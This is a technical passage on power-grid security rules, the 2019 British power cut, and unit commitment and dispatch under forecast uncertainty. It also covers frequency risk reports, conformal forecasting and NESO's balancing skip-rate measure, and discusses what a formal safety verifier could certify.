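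The three-node network from the previous section shows how much money corrective security can save compared with preventive security. Suppose each of the three lines has a limit of 80 MW, and consider only line failures. The cheapest dispatch sends 120 MW from node 1 and produces 30 MW in the town, at £9,000 an hour. If the direct line fails, all 120 MW flows through node 2 and overloads both remaining lines. Preventive security therefore requires capping node 1 at 80 MW and raising the town's generator to 70 MW, which costs £11,000 an hour. If the lines can carry 120 MW for 20 minutes, and the town's generator can add 40 MW in that time, the original dispatch meets the corrective rule and saves £2,000 an hour. But the proof then also depends on the generator responding and on staff giving the instruction in time.

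### More than one loss

An N-k rule covers the loss of any k elements at once. An N-1-1 rule covers two losses in sequence, with time between them for the operator to adjust the dispatch. A grid of 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each check took a hundredth of a second on one processor, the single losses would take 10 seconds, the pairs 83 minutes and the triples 19 days. The order of losses matters for N-1-1, which doubles the number of pairs.

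Many processors can share the work of checking every pair before a half-hour of dispatch, so computing time alone does not rule it out. The bigger obstacle is cost, because an operator would have to leave far more capacity idle to survive every pair of losses. Most pairs are also unrelated failures that will probably never coincide, so real rules add only selected pairs to the list, mainly those with a common cause.

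### The rules in force

In Great Britain the rule is part of NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026), which binds NESO and the companies that own the transmission network. NESO must secure the grid in its current state, with any lines already out for repair, against the loss of any single circuit or generating unit and against the largest loss of supply or demand. After a loss it must make the grid secure again "as soon as reasonably practicable", with no fixed deadline.

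The list also includes the loss of a double-circuit line (two circuits on the same towers), but the standard allows worse consequences in this case. Up to 1,500 MW of supply capacity may be lost, or up to 300 MW in bad weather if the lower limit can be met without a significant economic penalty. Planners in England and Wales must also allow for certain N-1-1 cases, in which one circuit fails while another is out of service.

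The table shows the main numerical limits, from the standard and from Bell's account of operating practice.

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Voltage on the 400 kV network before a fault | 380 to 420 kV |
| Voltage on the 400 kV network after a fault | 360 to 420 kV, or up to 440 kV for 15 minutes |
| Steady frequency | 49.5 to 50.5 Hz |
| Lowest frequency after the loss of one large unit | 49.2 Hz |
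| Frequency at which relays start to cut off consumers | 48.8 Hz |
| Largest loss of supply from a more common fault | 1,320 MW |
| Largest loss of supply from a rarer fault | 1,800 MW |

The two limits on lost supply guide the design of power station connections. Control room operators work from the largest loss that could happen with the plant running at that moment.

A verifier could use every number in the table directly, but some of the standard's wording is too vague for it to use. Frequency may go outside the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz only at intervals "which ought to reasonably be considered as infrequent", and only for a duration and by an amount that are "tolerable". The standard relies on a separate report on frequency risk to define these words, but Bell could not find clear definitions there.

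The European Union's System Operation Guideline, a 2017 regulation, defines three classes of contingency. An ordinary contingency is the loss of one element, and an exceptional one is the loss of several elements with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is the loss of several elements without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than a set reference incident. Each transmission operator must secure its grid against ordinary contingencies and against exceptional ones judged likely or serious enough under a common method. Unless its government decides otherwise, an operator need not comply with N-1 where the consequences would be only local and within its own area.

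The North American standard TPL-001 applies to planners, and separate standards cover control rooms. It has seven categories of contingency, ranging from single losses to combinations such as a fault with a circuit breaker that fails to open, two circuits on one tower, or a second loss after the operator has adjusted to the first. For some of the rarer combinations, planners may rely on cutting off consumers. Beyond the seven categories are "extreme events", such as the loss of a whole substation. Planners must study these and, if a cascade follows, consider ways to make it less likely or less severe, but the standard does not require them to build anything. Planners choose which contingencies to simulate according to which they expect to be worst, and must record their reasons.

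All three rules depend on a judgement about which losses are credible, and that judgement should change with the weather. Bell cites research in which faults on an overhead line were 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent in storms or very high winds as in normal conditions. If the rate on each of two lines rises a thousandfold, the chance that independent faults take out both in the same hour rises about a millionfold. An operator may therefore need to plan for a double fault in a storm that it could safely ignore in calm weather. Australia requires a periodic review of the omitted cases. The *Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2018), from the country's market operator, AEMO, describes this as covering "non-credible" contingencies that could lead to cascading failures.

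### The power cut of 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, and the line was back to normal about 20 seconds later, according to National Grid ESO's *The sequence of events of Friday 9th August 2019*. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, handled more than 1,000 lightning strikes a year without any consumer losing supply.

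This time two large generators failed to stay connected through the brief dip in voltage. TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* records that the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW and the Little Barford gas power station eventually lost 641 MW. Little Barford's losses came in three steps, and Current News' *Blackout investigation what went wrong at Hornsea One and Little Barford* gives the sizes and times of the last two. About 500 MW of small generators on local networks also disconnected.

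| Time after the strike | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | Small generators, about 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Almost at once | Hornsea, 737 MW | 1,237 MW |
| Almost at once | Little Barford steam turbine, 244 MW | 1,481 MW |
| About 1 minute | Little Barford gas turbine, 210 MW | 1,691 MW |
| About 1½ minutes | Little Barford gas turbine, 187 MW | 1,878 MW |

The operator was holding about 1 GW of fast response, according to *GB Power System* (2019), the interim report of E3C, a committee of government and industry. Frequency had begun to recover when the first gas turbine stopped. It then fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off about 1 GW of demand, according to The Energyst's *National Grid sheds light on blackout, response and protection*. More than a million consumers lost power. Frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first losses, but UKERC's *What happened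 to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* notes that rail services took much longer to recover.

On a literal reading of the standard, the grid was not secure that afternoon. The standard lists a fault on a single circuit as a secured event and forbids "unacceptable frequency conditions" after such an event. Frequency stayed below 49.5 Hz for more than a minute, which exceeded the time limit the operator worked to. Both the 2005 version of the standard and the present one count all the generation that a secured event disconnects towards the size of the loss.

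The operator's practice fits a narrower reading, in which a lightning strike and the loss of a power station are separate events because power stations are supposed to stay connected through a voltage dip. The operator held enough response for the largest single loss, a group of generators producing 967 MW. In National Grid ESO's *Publication of final technical report*, a spokesperson said the system had run within its operational guidelines. Ofgem thought the response left a "narrow margin for error" even for the 967 MW alone, as Utility Week reported. The margin was about 33 MW, far less than the roughly 500 MW of small generators whose loss the operator itself called normal for a lightning strike. Some providers also delivered about a quarter less response than they should have, though Ofgem did not believe full delivery would have kept everyone connected.

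The narrower reading better describes how the control room worked. On that reading, the operator complied with the rule, but the rule was too narrow. The operator itself suggested reviewing whether the standard should require more resilience, according to Current News' *National Grid ESO suggests security standards review in final blackout report*. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each for failing to stay connected.

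A verifier with the same list and assumptions would have approved the dispatch minutes before the strike, because its world model would have been wrong about how Hornsea and Little Barford behave during a voltage dip. A formal specification would at least have required someone to write that assumption down, and an engineer could then have asked for test results.

### Setting the list by probability

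One way to avoid an arbitrary list is to give every contingency a probability and a cost. A common measure is expected energy not supplied:

EENS = Σ (events per year × megawatts cut off × hours until restored)

An event that cuts off 1,000 MW for one hour every ten years adds an average of 100 MWh a year. So does a national blackout that cuts off 20,000 MW for five hours once in a thousand years. Few people would regard these as equally bad, and Bell suggests that a measure of risk might give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

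Conventional standards usually leave out the risk from contingencies that are not on the list, on the implicit assumption that it is small. Bell cites GARPUR, a European research project that began in 2013, for this observation. GARPUR proposed that operators choose the list again as conditions change. They could omit contingencies only while the combined expected cost of those omitted stayed below a set threshold. For the rest, they would minimise total expected cost while limiting the probability that the grid ends in an unacceptable state. The list would therefore grow automatically in a storm. The drawback is that operators would need a believable probability and cost for a very large number of events.

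Great Britain has adopted a simpler version for frequency alone. After the 2019 power cut, the standard was changed to require an annual Frequency Risk and Control Report, in which the system operator, NESO, weighs the likelihood of large frequency deviations against the cost of preventing them. Once Ofgem approves it, the report determines which events NESO must secure against.

The latest edition is the one for 2025, which took more than a year to win approval. Ofgem sent it back in December 2025, mainly because of concerns about the detail behind its assumptions, and approved it in May 2026 after NESO had supplied more evidence. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) sets out the policy:

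- NESO may reduce the minimum inertia of the grid from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds, a unit of stored energy, which it expects to save up to £96 million a year. It will pause at 110 for a trial of at least ten weeks.
- NESO must keep frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after the failure of any single large unit, such as a generator or an undersea cable.
- NESO need not pay for extra protection against network faults that also disconnect small generators, or against the simultaneous loss of several large units.
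- NESO will buy another 200 MW of very fast response, which comes mostly from batteries.

The exemption covers events like the one on 9 August 2019. NESO's staff told Bell that the response they hold would contain most network faults of this type anyway, but might not contain the largest. Full protection would double spending on the fast response and need more capacity than the market has.

NESO calculates that the policy reduces the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. If such events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year falls from about 13 to 4 per cent. This is close to the kind of statement Dalrymple wanted to prove, but it is an estimate, not a proven bound. Ofgem had asked Bell whether the risk was really that low, and he could not tell from the way NESO had presented its probabilities. Ofgem's decision is not entirely consistent,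 since it also says the extra response gives the same protection at 102 as NESO had at 120 without it.

The data are weakest for simultaneous losses. NESO estimated their probability from the few cases in six years of records in which two or more units failed within ten minutes of each other. Other assumptions tend to be cautious. For example, every simulation starts at 49.85 Hz, but the real frequency was above this 99.4 per cent of the time between January and November 2025. Bell thought inertia could probably fall without undue risk, but wanted NESO to show more clearly where it had been cautious.

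The delay left no time for a 2026 edition. NESO had to resubmit the 2025 report by 31 March 2026, one day before the next was due, and it needs about six months to produce one. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), Ofgem therefore excused NESO from producing that edition and set a deadline of 1 April 2027 for the following one. Ofgem saw no material effect on risk because the most recently approved policy stays in force. But that policy can go out of date as the grid changes, and a verifier that used it would then check against outdated rules until a new policy was approved.

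### Who decides what is safe enough

NESO's method estimates costs and probabilities, but Bell points out that it provides no way to judge which probability is acceptable. People disagree on the price of a lost megawatt-hour, which depends on who loses power, for how long and what else they can use. With an agreed price, one could in principle spend on protection until further spending would cost more than the losses it prevents. For now, NESO proposes a level of risk, an industry panel votes on it and Ofgem decides. Four panel members voted for the 2025 report and three abstained. Of the 15 organisations that answered Ofgem's consultation, Bell counted six in favour and nine against. He recommends that NESO lead a sector-wide discussion about which combinations of probability and impact are acceptable.

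Whoever sets the level, a grid can be compliant but unsafe, or safe but non-compliant. In 2019 the operator could defend its actions under the rules, but a million consumers lost power. On 23 June 2026, in extreme heat, frequency left NESO's normal operating range and flows exceeded several transmission limits, yet NESO says no consumer lost supply. Whistleblowers allege that the grid came close to serious disruption, which NESO denies, and Ofgem is examining what happened, according to Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens*.

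Bell found the present British rules on frequency so ambiguous that an inquiry into another power cut might be unable to determine what NESO should have done. One paragraph of the standard lists the faults after which frequency must stay acceptable, while another leaves the choice of events to the frequency risk report. It is unclear whether the report adds to the list or replaces it. A formal specification would have to settle this, but it would also need evidence about how equipment behaves. Bell has asked NESO to find out how often generators, cables and batteries disconnect during a disturbance when the rules require them to stay connected.

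## Scheduling and dispatch when wind and solar output is uncertain

The N-1 rule protects a grid against equipment failure, but the weather can also upset a plan. On 8 January 2025, a shortage of wind helped push the price of balancing power in Great Britain to £2,900 per megawatt-hour and the day's balancing cost to £21 million (Somers, 2026, *The Cost of Coverage*). Scheduling software already gives operators one mathematical guarantee, about cost. A safety guarantee also needs assumptions about how wrong the forecasts may be, and its cost depends heavily on how strong those assumptions are.

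### Unit commitment and economic dispatch

The day-ahead choice of which generators to run is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Elgersma, Aardal and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details*, set out the usual variables. For each generator in each hour t, u(t) is 1 if it is running and 0 if it is not, v(t) is 1 if it starts in that hour, w(t) is 1 if it shuts down, and p(t) is its output. The solver looks for the lowest total of fuel, running and start-up costs under conditions such as these, in simplified form:

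- Σ p(t) = D(t): all the generators together produce as much as consumers demand.
- Pmin u(t) ≤ p(t) ≤ Pmax u(t): a running generator stays between its minimum and maximum output, and one that is off produces nothing.
- u(t) − u(t−1) = v(t) − w(t): a generator changes state only by starting or shutting down.
- v(t−L+1) + … + v(t) ≤ u(t): a generator that started within the last L hours is still running. A similar condition sets a minimum time off.
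- −R ≤ p(t) − p(t−1) ≤ R: output changes by at most R per hour, with separate limits for starting and stopping.
- Σ (Pmax u(t) − p(t)) ≥ r(t): the running generators have at least r megawatts of spare capacity between them, as reserve.

Operators usually add limits on line flows from the DC model. The whole-number variables make the problem hard, since 50 generators have about a quadrillion on/off combinations in a single hour. Once the on/off decisions are fixed, choosing the generators' outputs is a continuous problem called economic dispatch. Computers solve it much faster, so operators can repeat it through the day as forecasts change.

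### The optimality gap as a certificate

A small example shows how a solver proves that a schedule is the cheapest. Suppose demand is 120 MW for one hour. Plant A can produce up to 100 MW at £50 per megawatt-hour. Plant B costs £60 per megawatt-hour plus £1,000 to start, and it must produce between 50 and 100 MW when it runs. The solver first allows B to be partly on. The cheapest schedule then has A at 100 MW and B one-fifth on at 20 MW, for £6,400. B cannot actually run this way, but £6,400 is a lower bound on the cost of any real schedule. The solver then considers B fully off and fully on. With B off, A cannot meet demand. With B on, the cheapest dispatch is 70 MW from A and 50 MW from B, for £7,500. There are no other cases, so £7,500 is provably the lowest cost.

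A real grid has too many cases for the solver to check them all, so it stops early and reports the optimality gap, which is the difference between the cost of its best schedule and the lower bound on the optimal cost, divided by the cost of that schedule. After the first step of the example, the gap would show only that the optimal schedule could cost at most 14.7 per cent less than the £7,500 schedule. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has its day-ahead solver stop at a gap of 0.1 per cent or after 1,200 seconds, according to *A Data-aided Security Constraint Prescreening Technique and Application to Real-world System* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2019).

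The gap is the kind of certificate that guaranteed-safe AI requires. It holds relative to a model and does not depend on how the solver found the schedule. A checker could confirm the bound by verifying the arithmetic for each case and checking that the cases cover every possibility. In practice, operators trust the gap that the solver reports, which it computes with rounded arithmetic.

Time pressure also weakens the certificate at MISO. Its model has more than 15,000 limits on line flows, most of them for N-1 contingencies, and including them all could make the problem too slow to solve. So MISO starts with a "watchlist" of a little over 200, tests the resulting schedule against the network and adds the limits it breaks. Pan (2020) describes operators as having time for only a few rounds of the full problem. They then fix the on/off decisions and adjust only the outputs, which is quicker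 but can produce a more expensive schedule. The solver's lower bound remains valid, because adding limits can only raise the true minimum cost, but the final schedule may cost over 0.1 per cent more than that bound.

Even a tiny optimality gap can leave companies' payments to chance. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) points out that the choice among near-optimal schedules is random, even though it determines which companies' plants run. Earlier studies found that this choice could shift large payments between companies, but Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs observe in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* that those studies had tried only one way of setting prices.

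Machine learning makes the gap more useful, because a learned scheduler's average performance can hide its errors. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained agents by trial and error to schedule 51 generators from a model of the Irish grid over 72 hours. The agents switched on about twice as many units as the optimum, at 39 to 64 per cent higher cost. During training they had sometimes switched units off at random, and spare units protected them from the penalty for unmet demand. A better-trained version fixed the on/off decisions it was confident about and left the rest to an exact solver, which then ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster. Costs came within 0.10 to 0.25 per cent of the best known, and within 1.1 per cent in the worst case.

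*Learning to Fix* (2026) tested similar shortcuts, in which a model predicts the probability that each unit should run and fixes the decision if that probability is high or low enough. The average gap stayed below 3 per cent, but the worst gap exceeded 90 per cent when the model fixed every unit with a probability above 90 or below 10 per cent. An operator with a lower bound for the full problem would notice and reject such a schedule. A bound from the shortened problem would not reveal the mistake, because it is calculated with those decisions already fixed.

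### The price of not knowing the distribution

An optimality gap of zero proves nothing about a day on which the wind differs from the forecast. Chance constraints are one way to include forecast error. They allow a limit to be broken, but only with a probability of at most ε. Let a line have limit F, and let its actual flow f be the planned flow m plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The constraint is

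Pr[f > F] ≤ ε

If the error is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), then f exceeds F with probability 1 − Φ((F − m)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. The constraint therefore becomes

m ≤ F − zσ, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

The random condition becomes an ordinary limit with a safety margin of zσ. For a line with a 100 MW limit and an error with a standard deviation σ of 10 MW, z is 1.645 at 5 per cent risk, so the operator may plan a flow of up to 83.6 MW. At 1 per cent risk, z is 2.326 and the maximum planned flow is 76.7 MW.

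Suppose the operator trusts the mean and standard deviation but not the assumption of a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that, whatever its distribution, a variable exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 1 per cent gives k = √99 ≈ 9.95. The margin is then 99.5 MW, so the operator may plan a flow of only 0.5 MW.

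The inequality is this strict because one possible distribution reaches its bound exactly, with the flow about 1 MW below plan 99 per cent of the time and 99.5 MW above it the other 1 per cent. Wind does not behave like that, but a mean and a standard deviation are not enough to rule it out. If the operator also assumes that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality allows 34.1 MW.

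The triangular network from the section on power flow shows roughly what each assumption costs. With no forecast error, the power station at node 1 can send all 150 MW to the town for £7,500 an hour, which loads the direct line to exactly 100 MW. Each megawatt of margin on that line moves 1.5 MW of generation from node 1 to the town's generator and adds £75 an hour. The last column assumes that the town's generator is large enough.

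| What the operator assumes about the error | Planned flow at 5% risk | Planned flow at 1% risk | Extra cost at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 83.6 MW | 76.7 MW | £1,745 an hour |
| Single peak, known mean and variance | 71.9 MW | 34.1 MW | £4,943 an hour |
| Known mean and variance only | 56.4 MW | 0.5 MW | £7,462 an hour |

The most cautious assumption roughly doubles the cost of supplying the town and leaves the line almost unused. A proof that assumes very little about the weather is possible, but hardly any operator would accept the extra cost.

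### Chance constraints on a large grid

Researchers had already tried chance constraints on networks of 5 and 30 nodes. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) gave a method that works on grids with thousands of nodes. Each controllable generator offsets a fixed share of the total wind forecast error, and the optimizer chooses these shares along with the planned outputs. Under the DC model, the error in each line's flow is then a weighted sum of the errors at the wind farms. If the wind farm errors are Gaussian and independent, the σ in the margin formula is easy to compute and the whole problem is convex.

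Bienstock and colleagues tested ordinary dispatch on a standard 118-node network with four wind sources supplying 5 per cent of demand, each with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average output. Five lines exceeded their limits at least 8 per cent of the time. On a 39-node network, their method could accept 30 per cent wind, while ordinary dispatch had to cut wind to 5 per cent to avoid overloading lines and cost nearly five times as much, with wind counted as free. Commercial solvers failed on the large cases. One ran for 3,392 seconds on a Polish grid of 2,746 nodes without finding a usable dispatch. Bienstock and colleagues solved a case of this size in about 30 seconds by adding constraints only as they were needed.

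They then tested how the dispatch performs when its assumptions fail, using a model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the north-western United States. The dispatch allowed each line a 2.27 per cent chance of overload. When the simulated wind followed a strongly lopsided distribution, the highest chance rose to 4.57 per cent, although some distributions with more extreme values than the Gaussian gave lower risks than planned. Underestimating the standard deviation by 25 per cent raised the chance to just under 6 per cent, while a 25 per cent error in the forecast average raised it to 15 per cent.

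### Correlated errors and many limits

Whether forecast errors at different wind farms can be treated as independent depends on the time scale. Bienstock and colleagues reasoned that wind at 10 metres per second travels 9 km in the 15 minutes between dispatches, so a gust at one farm does not reach another more than 10 km away in that time. This is reasonable for gusts, but a day-ahead forecast can mistime a whole weather front, so that errors at many farms are correlated.

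Suppose ten wind farms each add an error with a standard deviation of 3.16 MW to the flow on the 100 MW line. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 10 MW, and a planned flow of 76.7 MW has a 1 per cent risk of overloading the line. At the same planned flow, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair raises the standard deviation to 19.2 MW and the risk to 11 per cent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 31.6 MW and the risk is 23 per cent. The formula can include correlations without becoming much harder to solve, but someone has to estimate them. Cantelli's inequality does not protect against errors in those estimates, because it allows for any shape of distribution but still requires the correct variance.

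These constraints also apply to each line separately. If 100 lines each have an independent 1 per cent chance of overload, the chance that at least one is overloaded is 63 per cent. A joint chance constraint instead requires all the limits to hold together with probability 1 − ε. It is harder to compute, but operators can satisfy it by dividing the permitted risk among the lines. If each of 100 lines is allowed a 0.01 per cent risk, the chance of any overload cannot exceed 1 per cent, however the errors are correlated. The planned flow on the example line is then 62.8 MW. If the operator trusted only the mean and variance, the required margin would be 1,000 MW, which no plan for a 100 MW line could provide.

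### Sets, families and samples

Robust optimization replaces the probability with a set of possible errors and requires the dispatch to be safe for all of them. Bertsimas and colleagues developed an adaptive version for unit commitment in 2013, as *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) recounts. The operator commits generators first, nature then picks the worst error in the set, and the operator responds with the best available dispatch:

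minimise over u [ start-up cost + maximum over errors [ minimum dispatch cost ] ]

How much flow the operator can plan depends heavily on which deviations the set includes. Suppose each of ten wind farms could shift the flow on the 100 MW line by up to 10 MW. Protecting against all ten extremes at once leaves no room for a planned flow. If the set limits the total deviation to the equivalent of three farms at their extremes, the operator can plan 70 MW. The proof then covers every combination of deviations in the set, whether or not they are correlated, but none outside it.

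Distributionally robust methods require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a family. The calculation with Cantelli's inequality is an example, in which the family is all distributions with a given mean and variance. A smaller family, such as the distributions close to the historical record, gives a smaller margin.

Scenario methods sample possible outcomes and require the dispatch to be safe in all of them. For a convex problem with d decision variables, a standard theorem guarantees with confidence 1 − β that the risk of an unsafe outcome is at most ε, if there are at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) samples. With 100 variables, a risk of 1 per cent and a β of one in a million, that is about 22,800 samples, or 62 years of weather records if each day counts as one independent sample. A weather model can generate samples faster, but the guarantee then applies only to the distribution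 of weather the model produces. The theorem does not apply directly to on/off decisions, because they make the problem nonconvex.

| Method | Guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Individual chance constraints | Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε | The assumed distribution is right |
| Joint chance constraint | All limits hold together with probability at least 1 − ε | The distribution is right, including correlations |
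| Robust optimization | All limits hold for every error in the set | The real error lies in the set |
| Distributionally robust optimization | The chance constraint holds for every distribution in the family | The real distribution belongs to the family |
| Scenario method | The risk is at most ε, with stated confidence | The samples are independent draws from the real distribution |

A verifier can check the entries in the middle column, but those in the right-hand column are claims about the weather and need evidence from forecasts and their past errors.

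### Forecasts with coverage guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a band around a forecast that contains the actual outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any forecasting method, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. In the simplest version, a forecaster takes 99 past forecasts that were not used in training and ranks them by the size of their errors. The 90th smallest error becomes the half-width of the band around the next forecast. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the band contains the actual outcome with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weather violates this assumption because one windy hour tends to follow another and winter differs from summer.

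Somers measured the consequences at two British wind farms, Kelmarsh in the East Midlands and Penmanshiel in southern Scotland, using six forecasting methods. Conformal correction brought the coverage of the day-ahead bands close to the 90 per cent target on average, but several models' bands contained too many of the actual outputs in light winds and too few in strong winds. Calibrating separately for light, medium and strong forecast winds raised coverage in forecast strong winds to between 87 and 92 per cent and made the bands slightly narrower overall.

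The remaining failures came from the weather forecast. In 16 per cent of the periods with strong winds, the forecast had predicted medium winds, and only about 55 per cent of outcomes in those periods fell within the bands. Separate calibration did not help, because it can only sort periods by the forecast. In most of the misses in strong winds, output was higher than expected. This is more likely to overload lines leading away from the wind farms than to cause a shortage.

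Other researchers build the bands into the dispatch decision. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements* learns the shape of an uncertainty set that reflects how errors at different places are correlated, then uses conformal prediction to set its size. *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach* (2025) combines conformal bands with chance constraints to schedule data centres. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the cost of economic dispatch. Accepting 90 per cent coverage instead of certainty made the range of possible optimal costs up to two or three times narrower. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a cost estimate, but a safety limit usually needs far more than 90 per cent coverage.

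High coverage requires a lot of data. With n past errors, the method cannot give a finite band for a risk below 1/(n + 1). Somers used at most the latest 1,000 errors, so the lowest risk for which the method could give a finite band was about 0.1 per cent. A risk of one in 100,000 would require 99,999 errors, or 274 years of daily forecasts.

### Weather outside the record

Physics-based weather models solve equations that apply whether or not the weather breaks a record, whereas AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes a first global test of whether this difference matters. Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on events after 2017 that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979 to 2017. They concluded that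 the AI models were structurally limited in unprecedented conditions.

Those three models each give a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes. Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that these newer models missed far fewer heat records over land than the European centre's physics-based ensemble, and that their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated. *Beyond the record* also challenges the claim that AI models generally fail when weather exceeds past extremes.

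Better forecasts of record heat help operators, but they do not extend a coverage guarantee to it. The guarantee is based on past forecast errors, few of which come from record weather. A runtime monitor could switch to a more cautious backup, with more reserve, when a forecast falls outside the range of the calibration data. It would not have caught the misses at Kelmarsh and Penmanshiel until measurements showed the wind rising, because the forecast looked ordinary.

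### Learned forecasts and reserve in control rooms

NESO already uses machine learning to forecast solar output. Quartz Solar, a tool from the non-profit company Open Climate Fix, combines satellite images, weather forecasts and past generation. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* announced that the tool went live in NESO's control room in 2025. The company reports that it halved large errors and is 2.8 times as accurate as NESO's earlier tools. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) attributes the saving of £30 million a year to holding less reserve. That saving is about 1 per cent of Britain's balancing costs and required no formal proof. Physics-based models also remain important. The Met Office's *Forecasting for a more secure energy future* expects an upgrade to the Met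 Office's own modelling to improve wind and solar forecasts.

Choosing the amount of reserve is itself a chance-constrained problem, in which the random quantity is the national forecast error. The operator wants the smallest reserve r that keeps the probability of a shortfall larger than r acceptably low. NESO's predecessor used to agree the levels of one main type of reserve for a whole season, varying them only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends. A calm night and a stormy one in the same week could therefore have the same requirement.

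NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, spent £400,000 from 2021 to 2024 on a replacement for its method of setting reserve, according to its *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy, built the trial models for the new method, called Dynamic Reserve Setting. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes the models as recommending reserve from changing data such as wind forecasts. Engineers can adjust the acceptable risk and see how the cost changes, according to the Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*. Control room staff also required an explanation with every recommendation, and the project plan included running the old and new methods side by side for a period. These measures help staff judge a recommendation, but the risk level is still a statistical estimate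 without a proven bound.

MISO uses machine-learned forecasts of uncertainty to set the reserve requirements in its markets, according to *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026). In Great Britain, the first reserve models treated the country as a single point. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* describes a £700,000 follow-up project to estimate reserve needs by location, because spare capacity in Scotland cannot cover a shortfall in London if the lines between them are already full.

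## Great Britain's control room and the cheaper units it passes over

After the forecasts and reserve plans are made, control-room engineers decide minute by minute which generators and batteries should change their output. NESO publishes a measure of how often they pass over a cheaper unit for a more expensive one, and in July 2026 it was 39 per cent. This figure is weaker support than it seems for the sixth premise, that guaranteed-safe AI could add value beyond present methods, because part of the 39 per cent is not waste and most of the cost of balancing comes from elsewhere.

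### The Balancing Mechanism

Large power stations, wind farms and batteries, along with many groups of smaller ones, take part in a market called the Balancing Mechanism. For every half-hour, the company behind each unit tells NESO how much it plans to produce or consume. It can revise the plan until gate closure, an hour before the half-hour begins. It also submits prices for departing from the plan. An offer is a price for producing more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for producing less or consuming more.

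After gate closure, engineers accept the bids and offers they need. Each acceptance instructs one unit to change its output by a stated amount at a stated time. NESO pays for accepted offers. A gas power station usually pays NESO for an accepted bid, because it saves fuel when it turns down. NESO usually has to pay a wind farm to turn down, because the wind farm saves no fuel and may lose subsidy. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), accepted offers cost an average of £173.95 per megawatt-hour that month, and NESO received an average of £16.56 per megawatt-hour for accepted bids. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, by NESO's director of system operations, Craig Dyke, reports more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or over four a minute.

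Engineers take energy actions to correct the national balance between supply and demand. They take system actions to keep the network within its limits, for example by turning down wind farms in Scotland and turning up gas plants in England when the lines between the two countries are full. In *Britain Shut Its Cables for a Shortage That Never Came* (2026), the analyst Ben Watts describes a case from 22 September 2026. In under four hours, NESO paid two Welsh gas stations to produce 2,325 MWh more than planned, and paid gas plants around the Humber and in Lincolnshire, and batteries across the country, to produce 2,035 MWh less. The national balance changed by only 290 MWh, so most of these actions moved production from one place to another.

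### What counts as a skip

A skip occurs when engineers accept a unit although a cheaper one could have done the job. NESO developed its measure in 2024 with the consultancy LCP Delta. For each five-minute period, it takes the total volume that engineers accepted and finds the cheapest available volume that would have added up to the same total. This volume is "in merit". Any part of it that engineers did not accept counts as skipped, and

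skip rate = skipped volume / accepted volume

The result depends on what counts as available. NESO's *Skip rates* describes how the method removes volume in stages, numbered 0 to 5 in its datasets.

| Stage | What NESO removes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms, which cannot produce more than the wind allows |
| 2 | Volume that engineers could not reach in time or that network constraints blocked |
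| 3 | Volume accepted for system reasons |
| 4 | Volume that would have required reversing an earlier instruction |
| 5 | Units that need more than half an hour to start, or must stay on or off for that long |

The measure has two versions. The All-Balancing Mechanism rate divides the skipped volume by all actions, and the Post-System Action rate divides the same volume by energy actions alone. NESO's headline figure is the Post-System Action rate at Stage 5.

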